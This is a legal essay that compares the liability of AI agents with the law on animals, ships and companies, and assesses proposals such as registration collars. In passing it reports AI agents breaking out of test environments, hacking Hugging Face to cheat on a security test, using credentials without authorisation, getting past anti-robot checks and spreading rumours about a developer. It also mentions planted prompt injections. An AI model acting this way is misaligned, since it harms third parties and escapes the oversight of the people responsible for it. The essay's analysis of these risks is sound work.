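# What the law of animals, ships and companies teaches about the autonomy of AI agents

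## How the law deals with actors that are not human

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each one. It may place orders, move money, write and run software, or hand parts of the job to other agents. Sometimes it does something nobody asked for, and someone else suffers a loss. If that person seeks compensation, a court has to decide who is liable even though no human chose the harmful act.

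Courts and legislators faced this difficulty long before computers. Cattle wandered into a neighbour's corn, ships struck other ships while their owners were far away, and trading companies ran up debts that no single member had agreed to. Each time, lawyers had to settle what the actor was allowed to do, who would pay for the harm and where the money would come from. People now use their answers as models in the debate over AI agents.

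*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes MyCity, a New York City chatbot that advised people on running a business. It told employers that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips and dismiss staff for reporting sexual harassment. An AI model generated those answers, and nobody at City Hall had written them. MyCity only gave advice, but an agent can also act, and it may do so through other agents. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described to Farrar a person who gives one agent a task, which the agent then divides among thousands of subagents. No human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

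Businesses were already using such agents by late 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of agents have begun to work across firms, and that an agent can create copies of itself or sub-agents for part of a task. Blycha, Myint and colleagues also believe, though they have not measured it, that staff in most organisations use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. Some banks have started to block outside agents from customers' accounts because the industry has no agreed way to check what a customer authorised. In October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee opened its advice to the prime minister with a case in which an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to Medicare data. Three months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

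### The basic legal ideas

Lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. It need not be human. A company, for example, can own vans, sign a lease and be sued for unpaid rent. A thing, such as a bicycle, can be owned but cannot hold rights or duties, so nobody can owe it money.

The line between legal persons and everything else is less sharp than it sounds. On one version of the prevailing view, as Kurki (2023) describes it in *Legal Personhood*, anything that holds a single right or duty is a legal person. Kurki objects that animals would then qualify, because welfare laws give them protections much like rights, yet hardly any lawyers consider animals persons. On Kurki's own theory, personhood is a bundle of separate rights, powers and duties, and a person may hold most of them or only some.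 A drawback of this theory is that it leaves the boundary of personhood unclear. It is useful for AI agents because it implies that legislators can give them one of these rights, powers or duties without the rest.

A principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. When a shop assistant sells a coat, the assistant is the agent, the shop is the principal, and the contract binds the shop. The assistant's authority can come from the owner's instructions, but it can also come from appearances. If the owner has privately forbidden discounts and still puts the assistant behind the till, a customer who reasonably relies on an offered discount may be able to hold the shop to it. Lawyers call this ostensible authority. (In law an agent is itself a person, human or corporate. The "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computing and implies nothing of the kind.)

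Liability for harm usually depends on fault, which means carelessness or intent. A driver who hits a cyclist while looking at a phone is liable because a careful driver would have watched the road. Strict liability does not require fault. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, imagines a farmer whose pet wolf, tame until then, escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. The farmer is liable under the traditional common law (the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted it), however careful he was.

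Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If the driver with the phone was delivering parcels for an employer, the employer owes the cyclist damages too, even if it chose and trained its drivers carefully. An employer who knowingly hires an unlicensed driver is liable for its own carelessness, which is ordinary fault. The difference matters for machines because vicarious liability normally requires that somebody else has done wrong.

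The law also uses limited liability, bonds and registers. Limited liability means that owners lose at most what they invested, so a shareholder who paid £1,000 for shares loses only £1,000 if the company fails owing millions. American courts make exceptions for misconduct. Scherer mentions owners who knowingly put in too little to cover the company's debts, or who treat its assets "as a personal piggy bank". A bond is money, or a guarantor's promise, that someone puts up in advance to pay claims that others may prove later. A tenant's deposit works this way. A register is an official list that ties a name or number to a responsible person. If a witness notes a car's number plate, for example, the police can find its keeper.

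### Three meanings of "agency"

People who ask whether AI systems have, or should have, agency may be asking about the power to act with legal effect (such as making a contract), liability for harm, or holding rights, such as the right to own property or go to court. The law can assign any of these without the others.

Kurki separates rights, power and liability with two imaginary people, an infant called Mari and an adult called Solveig. Mari can own a house and is entitled to compensation if someone injures her. But a representative must sign and sue for her, and nobody holds her responsible for what she breaks. She has rights without power or liability, while Solveig has all three. The combination was much harsher under slavery in the United States before the Civil War. The criminal law held enslaved people liable as persons, but for most other purposes the law classed them as property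 and did not enforce their contracts.

Software can bind the firms behind it without owning or owing anything itself. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by a Singapore court in 2020, trades between computer programs bound the firms that used them, although no human had authorised or foreseen those particular trades. It remains uncertain how far this applies to AI agents. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement that the AI developer Anthropic filed before its share offering, in which the company warns investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions bind the user or the firm that deployed it.

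So an argument for one of the three does not by itself support the other two. A legislature could let AI agents make contracts without letting them own anything. It could also make a fund liable for the harm they cause without giving them the right to sue.

### No AI agent is yet a legal person

No legal system found so far treats an AI agent as a legal person, and Blycha and colleagues stated in November 2026 that none had given any AI system that status. The closest exception they name is the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs partly on blockchain software. The Marshall Islands and the American state of Wyoming recognise some forms of it as legal persons, but the legal person is the organisation, not the software. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reported in June 2026 that English law does not recognise AI as a legal person either.

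Judges seem unlikely to change this on their own. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, conclude from past cases that courts will hesitate to recognise AI as a legal person without legislation, and that the European Union's rules on data, liability and security together weigh against doing so. England's Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, has raised AI personality as an option without proposing it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. An Ohio bill, by contrast, would forbid it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*.

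Argentina has come closest to making an exception. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents would run and which could hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites legal analyses which found that the most autonomous form of company in the draft still needed a human representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Argentine journalists read the original text as naming no responsible human. In August the government retreated, and its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that a natural or legal person would have to answer for each automated company (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026).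 In late September *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) still described the measure as a bill, and said it would give AI legal personality. According to Stanciuc, though, the corporation would be the new legal person and the agents would manage it.

### Five questions for any such actor

The same five questions apply to a bull, a merchant ship, a company and an AI agent, so the old arrangements can be compared with the new ones.

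1. *What may the actor do alone?* A shop assistant may sell coats but not the shop. For AI agents, technical credentials show which systems an agent may enter. As Blycha and colleagues point out, they do not show under what legal authority it acts, or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.
2. *Who answers for harm?* It may be the owner, the user, the maker, the actor itself or nobody, and the ground may be fault, strict liability or vicarious liability.
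3. *From what money?* A court's award is worth only what the defendant can pay. Lawyers call a defendant who is too poor to pay "judgment-proof", and such a defendant also has little financial reason to take care.
4. *How do others identify the actor?* An injured person must be able to say which ship or which company did the damage. Even an AI system with full legal personality would need some equivalent of a name, a birth date and a national insurance number, the Law Commission observed.
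5. *How can someone stop it?* Police can impound a car and a judge can jail its driver. Blycha and colleagues note that sanctions work on people through their bodies, their property and their feelings, and that an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense. Scherer had already warned in 2016 that it would be hard to confine a system that runs in the cloud across several countries.

A good answer to one question can be useless without the others. Strict liability does not help a victim who cannot find the owner, and even a perfect register is little help if the defendant has no money.

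### Reasoning from old cases

Common-law judges must decide the claims before them without waiting for a statute, so they look for an earlier decision on similar facts and ask whether its rule should extend to the new case. Scherer expected American courts to handle AI cases this way because Congress seemed unlikely to legislate, and offered five models: the company, the animal, the employee, the child and the prisoner.

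Among scholars, Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain use medieval English animal law as a guide to sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. In Farrar's account, New York's chatbot is a Pomeranian because it is mostly harmless and has an owner who must put its mistakes right. An AI system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Freely copied models that pose little risk are foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody answers for are wolves, which medieval communities set out to exterminate.

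Applying old rules to AI agents has several advantages. Courts have used these rules to decide disputes for centuries, so people can roughly predict how a court will apply them, and similar victims get similar treatment. Courts also don't have to settle what an AI agent is first. Novelli and colleagues observe that the theoretical dispute over the nature of companies eventually gave way to practical needs for accountability and governance.

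The choice of comparison can decide the case. Suppose a retailer's ordering agent wipes a supplier's database. If the court likens the agent to a wolf, the retailer pays however careful it was. If the court prefers Scherer's other example, a Chihuahua, the retailer generally pays only if it knew that this particular agent was dangerous. If the court likens the agent to a company, the agent itself owes the damages, but it may have no assets. The facts of the incident do not settle which comparison is right, and Scherer concedes that a reader's preference probably depends on how sceptical that reader is of the technology. A court can hardly avoid comparisons altogether, since "it is only a tool" is also one. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both the tool comparison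 and legal personality for AI systems, and argue that liability must in the end fall on natural or legal persons.

Lawyers have long known the danger. Novelli and colleagues retell a parable that Gustav Schwarz published in 1908, in which ancient philosophers wake from centuries of sleep and see a streetcar. One reasons that a cart needs a horse, so there must be an invisible one. Another proposes that past or future horses pull it. A third decides that the streetcar company is a living creature that pulls the car. After more such theories, somebody finally suggests that it is a new kind of cart, moved by a different force. Later versions add a philosopher who asks how human beings control that force.

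The standard warning about analogy is that it can carry a rule over to a new case without the conditions that made the rule work. For example, the law divides a child's legal affairs between the child and a parent, and Blycha and colleagues argue that this works because the parent acts at the child's speed, can watch what the child does and can correct it before the next time. The person responsible for an AI agent faces many instances acting at machine speed, and a penalty on that person after the event has not been shown to change what the agent does next. If a court applied the rule about parents to AI agents, someone would have to pay for the harm, but nobody would have been in a position to prevent it.

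## Animals and their keepers

The oldest well-known version of the problem involves oxen. An ox moves by itself, its owner cannot watch it all day, and it cannot pay for the damage it does. Early laws often required that the animal be killed or given to the victim. Modern courts instead hold the keeper responsible, though for most animals the keeper's liability depends on what the keeper knew.

### Blaming the animal

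Chapter 21 of Exodus, in the Hebrew Bible, requires the community to stone an ox that gores someone to death and to leave its meat uneaten, but the owner goes free. If the ox had gored before and the owner had ignored a warning to pen it in, the owner must die too or pay a ransom. If an ox kills a neighbour's ox, the two owners sell the live animal and share the price. But if the owner of the live ox knew that it tended to gore, he must replace the dead one. Stoning removed a dangerous animal but gave the victim's family nothing, while the neighbour who lost an ox received some compensation.

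Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written code (about 450 BC), the owner of an animal that did damage could either pay for the damage or hand the animal to the victim. Lawyers call the second option noxal surrender, and it also applied to wrongs by slaves and by children under their father's power. An owner who chose it lost no more than the animal was worth, and the victim could put the animal to work or sell it. The claim followed the animal, so anyone who bought it before the victim sued became liable.

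Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook with the force of law, explains that nobody could bring this claim over a bear that had escaped, because a wild animal stopped belonging to its owner once it was free. Roman magistrates closed part of this gap with a separate penalty for anyone who kept a bear or a lion beside a public road, if the animal then hurt someone.

Some medieval courts put animals on trial. In 1386 the authorities at Falaise in Normandy executed a sow for killing a child. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned another sow, but it had no proof that her six piglets had taken part, although they had blood on them. Historians disagree about why communities held these trials. The trials got rid of the pig, which was a loss to its owner, but the bereaved family received no compensation.

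Under the English law of deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", when an animal or object caused a death, a coroner's jury valued it and the owner forfeited that sum to the Crown, even if no one had been careless. In theory the money went to charity. Juries also had to decide which parts of an object had caused the death. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that if a man died falling from the wheel of a standing cart, the owner forfeited only the wheel, but if a moving cart ran him over, the owner forfeited the whole cart and its load. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) connects the deodand with a belief that the animals and objects involved harboured evil spirits, and mentions a theory that lawsuits against ships and cargo descend from the deodand.

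The deodand had become a minor nuisance by the time railways arrived, but juries then began to use it against the railway companies. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and the jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and trucks. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and gave bereaved families a right to sue, but only if they could show that somebody's wrongful act had caused the death. Railways therefore no longer had to pay for deaths that were nobody's fault.

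These devices would achieve little against software. Under noxal surrender, the retailer whose ordering agent wipes a supplier's database could hand over the agent and owe nothing more. But the retailer could keep a copy, and the supplier would receive something it could probably have had for the price of a subscription. A deodand would at least raise money, but as with Blackstone's cart, a jury would have to decide which thing did the harm. It could be one running copy, the model or the data centre, and far more money would be at stake than with the cart.

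### Wild animals and tame ones

According to Alexander and colleagues, modern law either traces the harm done by an animal or object back to a person or treats the event as an "act of god". English judges traced harm to keepers by distinguishing wild animals, such as wolves, from tame ones, such as Chihuahuas. The keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, while the keeper of a tame one was strictly liable only after learning that this particular animal was dangerous. The rule for tame animals is the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". People often call it the "one free bite" rule, which is misleading because a keeper who has watched a dog lunge at visitors may know it is dangerous before it has bitten anyone.

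Judges classified animals by species and ignored individual temperament. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained circus elephant named Bullu was frightened by a barking dog, knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

Parliament replaced the judges' rules with the Animals Act 1971, but section 2 keeps the division. A species is dangerous if people do not commonly domesticate it in the British Isles and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless someone restrains them (or if any damage they do is likely to be severe). The keeper of such an animal is strictly liable even without knowing of the danger. For any other animal, the victim must prove three things:

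1. The animal was likely to cause damage of that kind unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. The reason was a characteristic that animals of the species do not normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper knew of that characteristic.

The House of Lords decided *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) on the words "particular circumstances". One night something unknown terrified the Henleys' horses in their field in Devon. The horses broke through the fence and bolted onto a main road, where one of them hit Mr Mirvahedy's car and badly injured him. The Henleys had not been careless, and their fencing was adequate, but the Lords held them liable by three votes to two. The majority's reason was that horses do not normally charge into traffic except when terrified, and the Henleys knew that. The two dissenting judges thought that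 a keeper should not be strictly liable when an animal behaves as any member of its species would in the same situation.

The decision made the keepers of tame animals liable for much more. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007) the Court of Appeal added that a keeper who knows how horses in general can behave in the circumstances that caused the accident can be liable even without knowing anything bad about the individual horse.

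American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers. Section 21 makes owners strictly liable when their animals, other than dogs and cats, stray onto someone's land and do harm there. Section 22 makes owners strictly liable for harm done by wild animals, defined as those of a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure people unless restrained. Section 23 applies strict liability to any animal whose owner knows or has reason to know that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind, if the harm results from those tendencies. All three sections cover only physical harm, meaning injury to a person or damage to land or tangible property, so they would not cover an AI agent emptying a bank account.

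Elsewhere legislators have often dropped the requirement that the keeper knew the animal was dangerous. In California a dog's owner is liable for a bite in a public place even if the dog had always been gentle. In civil-law countries, whose private law rests on codes, statutes make keepers of animals liable without fault, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). Germany makes an exception for domestic animals that serve their keeper's trade or livelihood. A farmer whose cow injures a walker can escape liability by proving that he took proper care, while the owner of a pet horse cannot. A court that applied this exception to AI agents would favour the businesses that use them most.

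### Leashes, licences and destruction orders

Damages are paid only after an animal has hurt someone, so legislators have also restricted where animals may go and who may keep them. In England a dog in a public place must wear a collar with its owner's name and address. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans several types of fighting dog, including the pit bull terrier. An owner who obtains an exemption must have the dog neutered and microchipped, insure against injury to other people, and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. A court can order a dangerous dog to be destroyed. Anyone who keeps a lion at home needs a council licence and liability insurance under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976.

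American law on big cats is stricter still. A few years after a television series showed how loosely private parks kept tigers, Congress banned private ownership of them outside accredited zoos, with an exception for some existing owners (Solove, 2026, *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*). Solove thinks the law deals more sanely with tigers than with AI, because developers release risky models to almost anyone for almost any purpose.

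Some of these controls have obvious counterparts for AI agents, such as limits on an agent's permissions in place of a leash. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who co-wrote the canine scheme for sorting AI systems, gives the example of a shopping site that lets agents browse but not buy. Destruction is harder to apply to AI agents, because deleting one copy of an agent leaves the others running.

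### Is an AI agent wild or tame?

A court would need a narrower category than "AI agents", which covers both a program that reorders printer paper and one that can break into a bank. Asking whether people have domesticated the thing may not help either, because the answer can depend on the legal test, as two English cases about camels show. In 1940 the Court of Appeal held that camels were tame, on evidence that none lived in the wild. Forty years later a court applying the Animals Act 1971 held that they were a dangerous species, because people do not commonly domesticate them in Britain.

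Liability can also depend on predictability. *The railway and the balloon* (Grossman, 2026) describes how Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo compared AI with two nineteenth-century inventions. American courts made balloonists strictly liable for crashing into a stranger's garden, because nobody could steer a balloon reliably. Railways disrupted far more lives, but they were predictable, so the companies were liable only for negligence. By this test, some AI agents look like balloons. *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026) notes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have reported agents breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms.

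*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* argues that strict liability presupposes a person who can control the danger. This seems to point the other way, but the two ideas are compatible. A circus cannot control an elephant's moods, but it can decide whether to keep an elephant, where to put it and how strong to make the chain. Similarly, a firm that uses an AI agent may be unable to predict what the agent will do, but it chooses which systems the agent can enter and how much the agent can spend.

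This suggests sorting agents by what they can access. An agent that drafts letters for a person to send would count as tame, and one that can move large sums or run commands on other people's computers would count as wild. Weinstock similarly says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. The difficulty is that an agent, unlike an animal with its fixed species, can change category quickly, such as when its user gives it a bank login.

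*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. Under the Act itself, a keeper is anyone who owns the animal or possesses it, so one animal can have several keepers. That fits AI agents quite well, because the user sets the task but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch it, change it and switch it off. Such a developer resembles a stable that boards other people's horses. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download is more like a breeder who has sold a foal and no longer has possession of it.

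#### Does a test report count as knowledge?

For a tame agent, liability depends on knowledge. Krook sees a gap here: if misbehaviour is random and sporadic, an agent may never have done anything dangerous before, and its user would then have no knowledge and no liability. (Krook applies the knowledge test even to dangerous species, which the Act does not do, so the gap exists only for tame ones.)

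Developers' own tests could fill much of this gap. Suppose a developer publishes a report showing that its model sometimes uses passwords it finds when it cannot finish a task any other way. A firm deploys the model as an agent, which gets stuck and uses a stranger's password to delete files. After *Mirvahedy* and *Welsh v Stokes*, an English court could compare the agent to a horse that bolts when terrified. It would then be enough that the firm knew how the model behaves when stuck, even if it knew nothing about its own agent in particular.

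But the firm must actually know of the characteristics, because the Act requires them to be "known to that keeper". A report that nobody at the firm has opened may not be enough. The knowledge of an employee in charge of the animal also counts, so a firm could become liable because one engineer in charge of the agent had read the report. That gives firms a reason not to read such reports and developers a reason not to test. The American wording is better on this point because an owner who has "reason to know" is also liable. A prominent warning from the developer would probably give a firm reason to know.

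The American rule has a different weakness. It applies only to tendencies that are abnormal for the category, so it helps victims less as a fault becomes more common among AI agents. If tests showed that every leading model occasionally takes a stranger's password, that tendency would be normal and section 23 would not apply. A victim would then have to prove negligence or persuade the court that the whole category is wild.

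#### Does one copy's misconduct put every keeper on notice?

A dog's bite is very weak evidence about how its littermates will behave. Misconduct by one copy of a model is much stronger evidence about the other copies, because they share the same internal settings. It isn't conclusive, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and what it has read while working. For example, a copy that deleted files while running a company's servers may reveal little about a copy that books restaurant tables.

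A sensible rule would therefore put a keeper on notice when the keeper learns of misconduct by the same version of the model in a similar job. One email from a developer to all its customers could put them all on notice at once, and they would have to restrain thousands of agents previously treated as tame or accept strict liability. The developer might then release a corrected version, and the courts would have to decide whether knowledge of the earlier misconduct still counted against the new version. Animal law offers little guidance on this, since nobody can retrain a whole breed at once.

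### A charter for AI agents

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues have turned the comparison with dogs into a legislative proposal, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They use the canine scheme's two measures, danger and the tie to an owner, and call the second domesticity. Their model is the Charter of the Forest, issued in Henry III's name in 1217, and the laws that accompanied it. Forest law required owners to have their dogs "lawed", which meant cutting three claws from a forefoot so that the dog could not chase the king's deer. Under the Charter, officials inspected the dogs every third year, and the owner of an unlawed dog paid three shillings. Wolves had no owner to fine, and in 1281 Edward I commissioned Peter Corbet to destroy all the wolves in several western counties.

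For agents with an owner, Boddy and colleagues propose a digital collar, an identification system that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. *AI dog collars* (Fung, 2026) quotes a description in which the collar would also record the agent's permissions and authority. Agents without an identifiable owner could incorporate, which would give them their own legal identity. An incorporated agent would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, so that anyone it harmed could claim compensation. Boddy and colleagues expect some wild agents to incorporate because they would otherwise be shut out, and call this self-domestication.

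An agent can lose its owner in several ways. Weinstock describes layers of agents reporting to other agents until none has a link to any person. He also describes forgotten agents that keep running after their task is over, which he compares to stray dogs. His example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a volunteer on an open-source software project after the volunteer rejected its code. A wolf would be an ownerless agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet.

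Fung doubts that such agents are out of anyone's control. He argues that developers wrote them and could restrain them. Outsiders cannot reconstruct what thousands of subagents did, but he says the companies that sell them can, because they keep logs, though they lack an incentive to do it. If he is right, many agents that seem ownerless have owners who would rather not come forward, and the first remedy is to make the developer produce the logs. This would not help with a model that strangers have copied and altered on their own machines. Fung also objects that a collar does nothing about harm that has already happened. That is true, but number plates have the same limit and are still useful.

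Registration would probably attract the ownerless agents that cause the least trouble. Weinstock uses a story about how wolves became dogs to explain why such an agent might register. In the story, the wolves sat at the edge of the village and behaved themselves so that people would feed them. To register, an agent would need a goal that requires something only the open network offers, the ability to understand the terms, and money for the assets or the premium. An agent that earns money by trading might meet all three conditions. A forgotten agent repeating an old task might meet none of them, and an agent pursuing fraud would do better to steal another agent's registration. Farrar reports that researchers found similar behaviour in Chinese-made agents, which tried to get past websites' anti-robot checks and used security credentials without authorisation.

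The premium may also be a serious obstacle. Solove quotes Anthropic's share-offering documents, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a leading developer may be unable to buy enough cover, an agent with no owner and no track record will find it even harder.

The proposal could also encourage abandonment. A user who owes damages for an agent's mistakes could cut every link to it, so that it registers as an ownerless agent with a small fund. Later victims could then claim only against that fund. The Animals Act prevents this for animals: if an animal stops belonging to anyone, its last keeper remains liable until someone else becomes its keeper. The Roman rule about the escaped bear was the opposite. A charter for AI agents would need a rule like the Act's, and would also have to provide that an agent's own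 incorporation does not release its last keeper.

The threat of exclusion works only if someone can carry it out. Joshua Joseph, who teaches the canine scheme with Weinstock, told Farrar that shutting off a rogue agent would require tracing the harm to an agent, finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible for that hardware, and having some means of forcing a shutdown. The agent might be running in a foreign data centre or on thousands of hijacked computers.

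Turning an agent away is easier than catching it. Weinstock imagines a bank's website that refuses any agent without a collar, and some banks have already begun to block outside agents. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator can switch off. Nobody could destroy such an agent, so they expect control to shift to the services it uses. Issuers of digital currency could freeze its money, and websites could drop it from their listings. They call this quarantine rather than culling. Turning agents away seems the most workable part of the scheme, because each bank or shop can act alone and has its own reasons to do so. But it protects only those that check, and an uncollared agent could still deal with everyone else.

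### What animals do not do

Hu and Fangting point out that every domesticated species has produced a feral population, because some animals always escape. Free-ranging cats kill at least 1.3 billion birds a year in the United States, and generally nobody is liable for them. An AI agent can copy itself far faster than cats breed, and neither a fine nor a destruction order has much effect on an agent with spare copies. Krook notes that a penalty on one copy is easy to avoid by starting another, whereas a penalty on the whole model also falls on copies that did nothing wrong.

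A chatbot is hard to identify as a single entity. The Institute for Family Studies describes it as an interface to a model that runs across many data centres, and asks whether the interface or the model would be the responsible entity. Joseph adds that people picture harm by animals as a single violent act, whereas AI agents may do harm as a swarm in which each agent looks low-risk.

Animal law has a rule for harm done by several animals together. In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), two dogs with different owners attacked a flock of sheep, and the House of Lords held each owner liable for all the damage. That is fair when both dogs were biting. But if ten thousand agents each place one harmless order and together buy up a market's whole supply of a medicine, the same rule would let a victim recover the entire loss from any one user. Under the scienter rule, probably no user would be liable, because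 no single agent had shown a dangerous tendency.

Unlike an animal, an AI agent can also take written instructions from strangers. It reads web pages and emails as it works, and some of them may contain planted commands. The keeper of a dangerous animal generally remains liable when an outsider provokes it, as the circus did when someone else's dog frightened Bullu. Applying that rule to agents would give victims a defendant they can find, but it would make the keeper pay for a stranger's deliberate wrong.

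A dog cannot make a contract. The rules about keepers deal with bites, trampled crops and broken fences, so they don't help a supplier work out whether an AI agent's order for 40,000 chairs binds the retailer that uses the agent.

Fences hold cows because cows do not study them for weaknesses. The Henleys' fencing was adequate for horses and failed only when the animals panicked. An AI agent can test a barrier methodically, look up how others have got through and try again thousands of times. According to Farrar, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a security test and got out onto the internet to do it. A barrier that is adequate for one model may be useless against the next, so a court that asked only whether the keeper had built a reasonable barrier would have to reconsider the question with each new model.

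## The ship as defendant

A rule about keepers works only if the victim can find the keeper and the keeper can pay. With ships, both were often doubtful. A merchant in Hull whose brig sank in a collision off New York might have to sue the other ship's owner, a stranger in Lisbon, over something the captain had done when a letter from the owner would have taken weeks to reach him. Maritime courts let the merchant proceed against the other ship instead. Lawyers call this an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing", as opposed to an action in personam, against a person. A court could seize the ship in harbour, sell it and pay the victim from the proceeds, sometimes even when the owner was blameless.

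### The *Malek Adhel*

The brig *Malek Adhel* left New York on 30 June 1840 for Guaymas, on Mexico's western coast. It carried a cannon and some pistols and daggers, which was normal for the voyage. Its owners, the New York firm of Peter Harmony, had put Joseph Nunez in command. The first mate, John Myers, later testified about what Nunez did, and his account takes up much of the report of the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844).

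A few days out, Nunez forgot to wind the chronometer, the clock that sailors use to work out longitude. On 6 July he chased a British ship, fired a blank and made its crew bring over their chronometer so he could reset his. A few days later he stopped an American brig, the *Sullivan*, with a live shot. He raised a foreign flag, told his crew not to speak English and asked for lamp oil, although he had enough for a year. When the *Sullivan* sailed off without giving him any, he had his gunner fire at it. Another ship had run out of water, and he gave it two barrels and some bread.

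On the night of 4 August, Nunez fired on a Portuguese vessel and sent armed men aboard. He charged its captain twenty dollars for the shot and ten more for a keg of oil knocked over by the cannon's recoil. The man he sent to collect the money was ashamed to ask for the ten, and the men returned with twenty dollars, a jar of sweets and a dog. About a week later the *Malek Adhel* and a British brig, the *Albert*, ran into each other. Nunez fired at the *Albert* until his powder ran out, then offered his crew $500 to fetch its captain for a flogging. Myers answered "God only knows" when the *Albert*'s captain asked him where the *Malek Adhel* was going.

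At Bahia in Brazil, the crew refused to work until they had seen the American consul, and an American warship seized the brig. The government asked a court in Baltimore to condemn the brig, or declare it forfeit. An 1819 Act of Congress allowed this for any vessel that had made a "piratical aggression". The government's lawyers formally admitted that the owners had never planned or authorised the attacks. The owners' lawyers argued that confiscation would punish one man for another's crime. They added that if Nunez was a pirate, the owners were his first victims, because he had run off with their ship.

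The Supreme Court unanimously condemned the brig. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that the Act made no exception for innocent owners, and that the vessel is "treated as the offender" whatever the owner has done. Maritime courts had long done this, he wrote, "from the necessity of the case", because there was no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or ensure that victims were compensated. Story added that an owner "impliedly submits" to the risk that the captain and crew will cause the loss of the ship. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded in an earlier case that "inanimate matter can commit no offence", but reasoned that the crew puts the ship in motion and that the ship "acts and speaks by the master" (the captain).

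The argument from necessity does not fit these facts well. The owners' firm was in New York, where anybody could have sued it. The obstacle to holding the owners liable was that they had done nothing wrong, and their lawyers argued that an employer was not liable for deliberate wrongs beyond an employee's authority. The argument from implied submission is stronger. The owners chose the captain, Nunez, who according to Myers did not know how to manage a chronometer, which was part of his job.

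The same firm owned the ship and its cargo, but it lost only the ship. The Court returned the cargo because the Act did not mention it and, under the law of nations, an owner generally lost cargo only by taking part in the wrong or authorising it. Nunez's victims received none of the ship's price, which the Act divided between the government and the captors. Story explained that for ordinary wrongs at sea, maritime law awards compensation and does not confiscate the ship. Compensation is the more useful model for AI agents, since most people harmed by an agent will want to recover the money they lost.

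In an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case, *The Palmyra* (1827), a privateer's lawyers argued that the government had to convict a person before it could confiscate a ship. Story held that the case against the ship was independent of any criminal case against a person. A similar rule would matter if an AI agent broke into a computer without being told to, because there might be nobody to convict.

### How a claim against a ship works

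If a freighter runs down a fishing boat, the fisherman has a maritime lien from the moment of the collision, a claim attached to the freighter itself. He does not need to register the lien or possess the freighter. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, notes that some lawyers therefore call it a "secret lien", and that it survives a sale even to a buyer who knew nothing about it. The fisherman can lose it by waiting too long to enforce it.

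He enforces the lien in five steps:

1. He files a claim, and a court officer arrests the freighter, which then may not leave port.
2. The owner usually appears in court, because an idle ship loses money every day, and offers a bond or other security so that the court will release it.
3. If nobody appears, the court can give judgment by default.
4. The court sells the freighter, usually at auction. The buyer takes it free of all earlier liens, and the claimants look to the price instead.
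5. The court pays the claimants in order of rank.

An action in rem lets the fisherman sue the freighter itself and have it sold to pay his claim, but he still has to show that someone navigated it badly.

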